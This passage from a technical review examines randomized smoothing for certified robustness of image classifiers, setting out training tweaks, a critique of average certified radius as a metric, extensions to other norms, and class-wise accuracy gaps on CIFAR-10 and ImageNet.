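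- **Dropping hard images.** After 60 or 70 of the 150 training epochs, they estimate p_A for each training image from 100 noisy copies and discard those below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on σ. This keeps 91% of the images at σ = 0.25, 80% at σ = 0.5 and 58% at σ = 1.
- **Reweighting the rest.** Every ten epochs, they estimate each image's radius from 16 noisy copies and draw images with larger radii more often. With so few copies, the easiest images appear at most 1.6 times as often as the hardest.
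- **Searching for adversarial noise.** If the network classifies a noisy copy correctly, they change the noise in up to six gradient steps until the network makes a mistake. After each step, they rescale the noise to its original length. All Gaussian noise vectors of the same length are equally likely, so the search can move anywhere on that sphere. Copies that the network already gets wrong stay unchanged.

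The resulting ACRs on CIFAR-10 were 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 at the three noise levels, compared with 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS, the best earlier method. Only the lead at σ = 1 is clear. Over three training runs at σ = 0.25, the mean was 0.561, slightly below CAT-RS. On ImageNet, a version without the reweighting came close to the best earlier ACR at each noise level but did not beat it.

An ablation in the same study tests the changes separately and in pairs, and its results suggest a way to use them that loses less clean accuracy. The table shows results at σ = 0.5 and includes the stronger of the two noise-augmentation networks that Sun and colleagues report at that noise level.

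| Training at σ = 0.5 | ACR | Clean accuracy | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| Dropping and reweighting | 0.672 | 68.5% | 60.1% | 51.0% | 32.4% | 16.7% |
| All three changes | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

Dropping and reweighting raise certified accuracy at every positive radius and leave clean accuracy almost unchanged. The adversarial noise causes nearly all of the loss in clean accuracy. At σ = 0.25, reweighting alone keeps clean accuracy at 81.3% and raises certified accuracy by 3 to 4 points at each larger radius. At σ = 1, dropping and reweighting together reduce clean accuracy by 2.7 points. Neglecting hard images therefore lowers clean accuracy only slightly, presumably because the network would have misclassified many similar test images anyway.

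### Better measures

Ranking methods by ACR is common. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on general smoothing methods, published at major conferences between 2020 and 2024, and found that seven claimed the best results so far based on ACR alone. They recommend two replacements for ACR.

For a fixed number of samples, they suggest reporting the best certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius, as in the earlier comparison with CAT-RS. This shows which network to use for a chosen radius, but not how well one network performs at several radii, so it is useful to report clean accuracy as well.

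They suggest comparing the full distribution of p_A when a comparison should hold for any number of samples. One network is better than another if, for every threshold from 0.5 to 1, more of its images have p_A above the threshold. By this standard, CAT-RS beats both SmoothMix and MACER at σ = 1. None of the objectives beats noise augmentation at the same σ, because noise augmentation has the most images above every threshold from 0.5 to about 0.65.

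A developer can also use the distribution to predict the effect of a smaller sample without running the network again. At σ = 1 with 100,000 samples, p_A must exceed 0.69 to certify an image at radius 0.5, and the network with all three changes certifies 36.5% of images. With 100 samples and a failure probability of 0.01, p_A must be about 0.81, and the expected certified accuracy falls to 31.6%.

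Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier training methods improved certified accuracy at large radii. They object only to a measure that hides the accompanying loss of clean accuracy.

### The same question in other norms

Sun and colleagues measured only l_2 radii, so what follows is inference from the radius formulas.

For Gaussian noise, the same trade-off applies in every norm because the networks and their p_A values do not change. On CIFAR-10, the crossover radii at σ = 1 correspond to l_infinity radii between 1.9/255 and 2.8/255.

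For other noise, the ACR's bias depends on the slope of the radius formula. Under uniform noise the slope is constant, so raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.018λ to an image's l_1 radius, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.76 adds 0.52λ. In the two-class example, the constant classifier's ACR cannot exceed 0.5λ, while the better classifier's ACR approaches 0.8λ. Laplace noise makes the bias worse. With 100,000 samples, the constant classifier would have an l_1 ACR of 3.14σ, compared with 1.12σ for the better classifier.

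Under uniform noise, the ACR divided by λ is the mean of 2(p_A − 1/2), with misclassified images and abstentions counted as zero. The next table approximates this linear score from the p_A values behind the published l_2 results for Gaussian noise at σ = 1. The scores are not l_1 certificates, because the networks would have different p_A values under uniform noise.

| Training at σ = 1 | Gaussian ACR | Linear score |
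|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 0.534 | 0.30 |
| MACER | 0.760 | 0.31 |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 0.34 |
| Dropping and reweighting | 0.736 | 0.35 |
| All three changes | 0.844 | 0.33 |

CAT-RS has a 53% higher ACR than noise augmentation, but its linear score is only about 10% higher. Adding adversarial noise on top of dropping and reweighting raises the ACR but lowers the linear score. For l_1 with uniform noise, those two changes therefore look more promising than methods that push easy images towards certainty. Reweighting based on the uniform radius would also favour the easiest images less.

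Even with a better-behaved ACR, clean accuracy still falls. Stability training lowered it by 5 to 10 points at fixed noise in the l_1 experiments, and images with p_A below one half still add nothing to ACR under any noise.

### Newer methods

The critique seems to have received no direct reply, and some later papers still use the ACR. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) analyses how both the ACR and certified accuracy fall when certification uses fewer samples. For certified accuracy, it averages over thresholds on p_A spread evenly between one half and 1. That average equals the linear score above, so it does not give easy images the extra weight that the ACR does.

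Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, report both the ACR and certified accuracy for an objective that comes close to improving on its baseline everywhere. They start from a classifier behind a diffusion denoiser. The denoiser misjudges some of the noise, so its output differs from the clean images on which the classifier was trained. Carlini and colleagues had fine-tuned the classifier on denoised images with random noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues first adjust the noise by a gradient step that makes the denoised image harder to classify. These are the l_2 results on ImageNet:

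| Fine-tuning noise | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 32% | 22% |
| Adversarial | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 38% | 29% |

Clean accuracy also rose, from 76% to 79% for the networks used up to radius 1.5 and from 67% to 68% for the others. But the test used only 100 images, so each percentage point is a single image. On CIFAR-10, with 500 images, the results varied by radius. At radius 1, certified accuracy rose from 42.8% to 46.6% and clean accuracy from 72.8% to 75.2%. At radius 0.25, certified accuracy did not change, and clean accuracy fell by almost 4 points.

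The certified choice of noise level described earlier is meant to reduce the loss of clean accuracy from more noise. In that later work, Sun and colleagues report certified accuracy at each radius instead of the ACR. On CIFAR-10, their fine-tuned system had a clean accuracy of 70.5% and certified 6.7% of images at radius 2, compared with 48.0% and 4.9% for a fixed σ of 1. Part of this gain comes from the fine-tuning. Without it, clean accuracy was still 68.3%, but the system certified only 3.5% of images at radius 2.

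The same system can also send images to different networks, each trained for its own noise level. For σ = 1, Sun and colleagues used the network from their critique as the expert for large radii. They had built it to expose the weakness of the ACR, but it proved useful when combined with another network that handles small radii.

### Uneven costs between classes

Average accuracy can also hide large differences between classes. With noise augmentation on CIFAR-10, Mohapatra and colleagues found a clean accuracy of 67% for cats and 92% for automobiles at σ = 0.12, and 22% for cats and 68% for ships at σ = 1. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) also reports high error rates for cats and dogs and low ones for cars and ships under smoothing. Ordinary adversarial training produces a similar pattern, so smoothing is not its only cause.

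Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the widening gap to the shape of the decision regions. Suppose a class occupies the interval from −1 to 1 on a line, with other classes on both sides. When noise is added to the point at the centre, 95% of the noisy copies stay inside the interval at σ = 0.5 and 68% at σ = 1. At σ = 1.5, fewer than half do, and smoothing can no longer certify any point of the class. A class that extends without limit in one direction does not disappear in this way. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that every bounded region shrinks under enough Gaussian noise. If a class's region lies within the volume spanned by the training images, smoothing cannot certify any image in it once σ exceeds about 0.71, whatever the number of pixels.

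Noise augmentation counteracts the shrinkage by expanding compact classes during training. Without it, accuracy at σ = 0.12 ranged from 0% for the worst class to 100% for the best. At σ = 0.5, increasing the number of noisy copies per image from one to 25 raised the worst class's accuracy from 46% to 52%, but using 50 copies lowered it to 0%.

Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, add a penalty that targets the worst class. They collect the smoothed classifier's mistakes in a confusion matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the share of images from class j that the classifier assigns to class i, and the diagonal is zero. Each column therefore adds up to the error rate of one class. They derive a bound on the worst class's error rate that increases with the matrix's largest eigenvalue.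 In each epoch, training works as follows:

1. Classify the training images using 100 noise samples and fill in the matrix.
2. Calculate how strongly each entry affects the largest eigenvalue.
3. Add a penalty to the loss of each image that the classifier gets wrong or nearly wrong, weighted by the effect of the corresponding entry.

In step 2, Jin and colleagues use the largest singular value rather than the largest eigenvalue. This is safer because the largest eigenvalue can be zero for a classifier that often mistakes cats for dogs but makes no other mistakes.

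They fine-tuned existing CIFAR-10 networks for ten epochs. The table gives certified accuracy before and after, starting from networks with noise augmentation.

| σ and l_2 radius | Overall: before | Overall: after | Worst class: before | Worst class: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12, radius 0.25 | 58.6% | 59.4% | 26% | 30% |
| 0.25, radius 0.25 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 32% | 42% |
| 0.25, radius 0.5 | 42.8% | 43.8% | 20% | 24% |
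| 0.5, radius 0.5 | 41.4% | 41.2% | 14% | 20% |
| 0.5, radius 1.0 | 23.4% | 23.6% | 2% | 4% |

Worst-class accuracy improves in every row, and overall accuracy hardly changes. However, each class has only 50 test images, so the largest gain is just five images. On TinyImageNet, worst-class accuracy at radius 0.05 rose from 12% to 18%, a gain of three images.

In the same tests, stronger objectives harmed the worst class in some settings but not others. At σ = 0.5 and radius 0.12, worst-class accuracy was 26% for SmoothAdv and 36% for noise augmentation, although their overall accuracy was nearly equal. At σ = 0.12 and the same radius, SmoothAdv had the higher worst-class accuracy, at 46% compared with 38%.

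All of these class-wise results use Gaussian noise. Uniform noise may produce similar gaps in l_1, especially at the high noise levels that large radii require. In the one-dimensional example, the middle class loses its majority at σ = 1.15 under uniform noise, 1.48 under Gaussian noise, and 2.04 under Laplace noise. Like the consistency penalty, the eigenvalue penalty would work with uniform or splitting noise.
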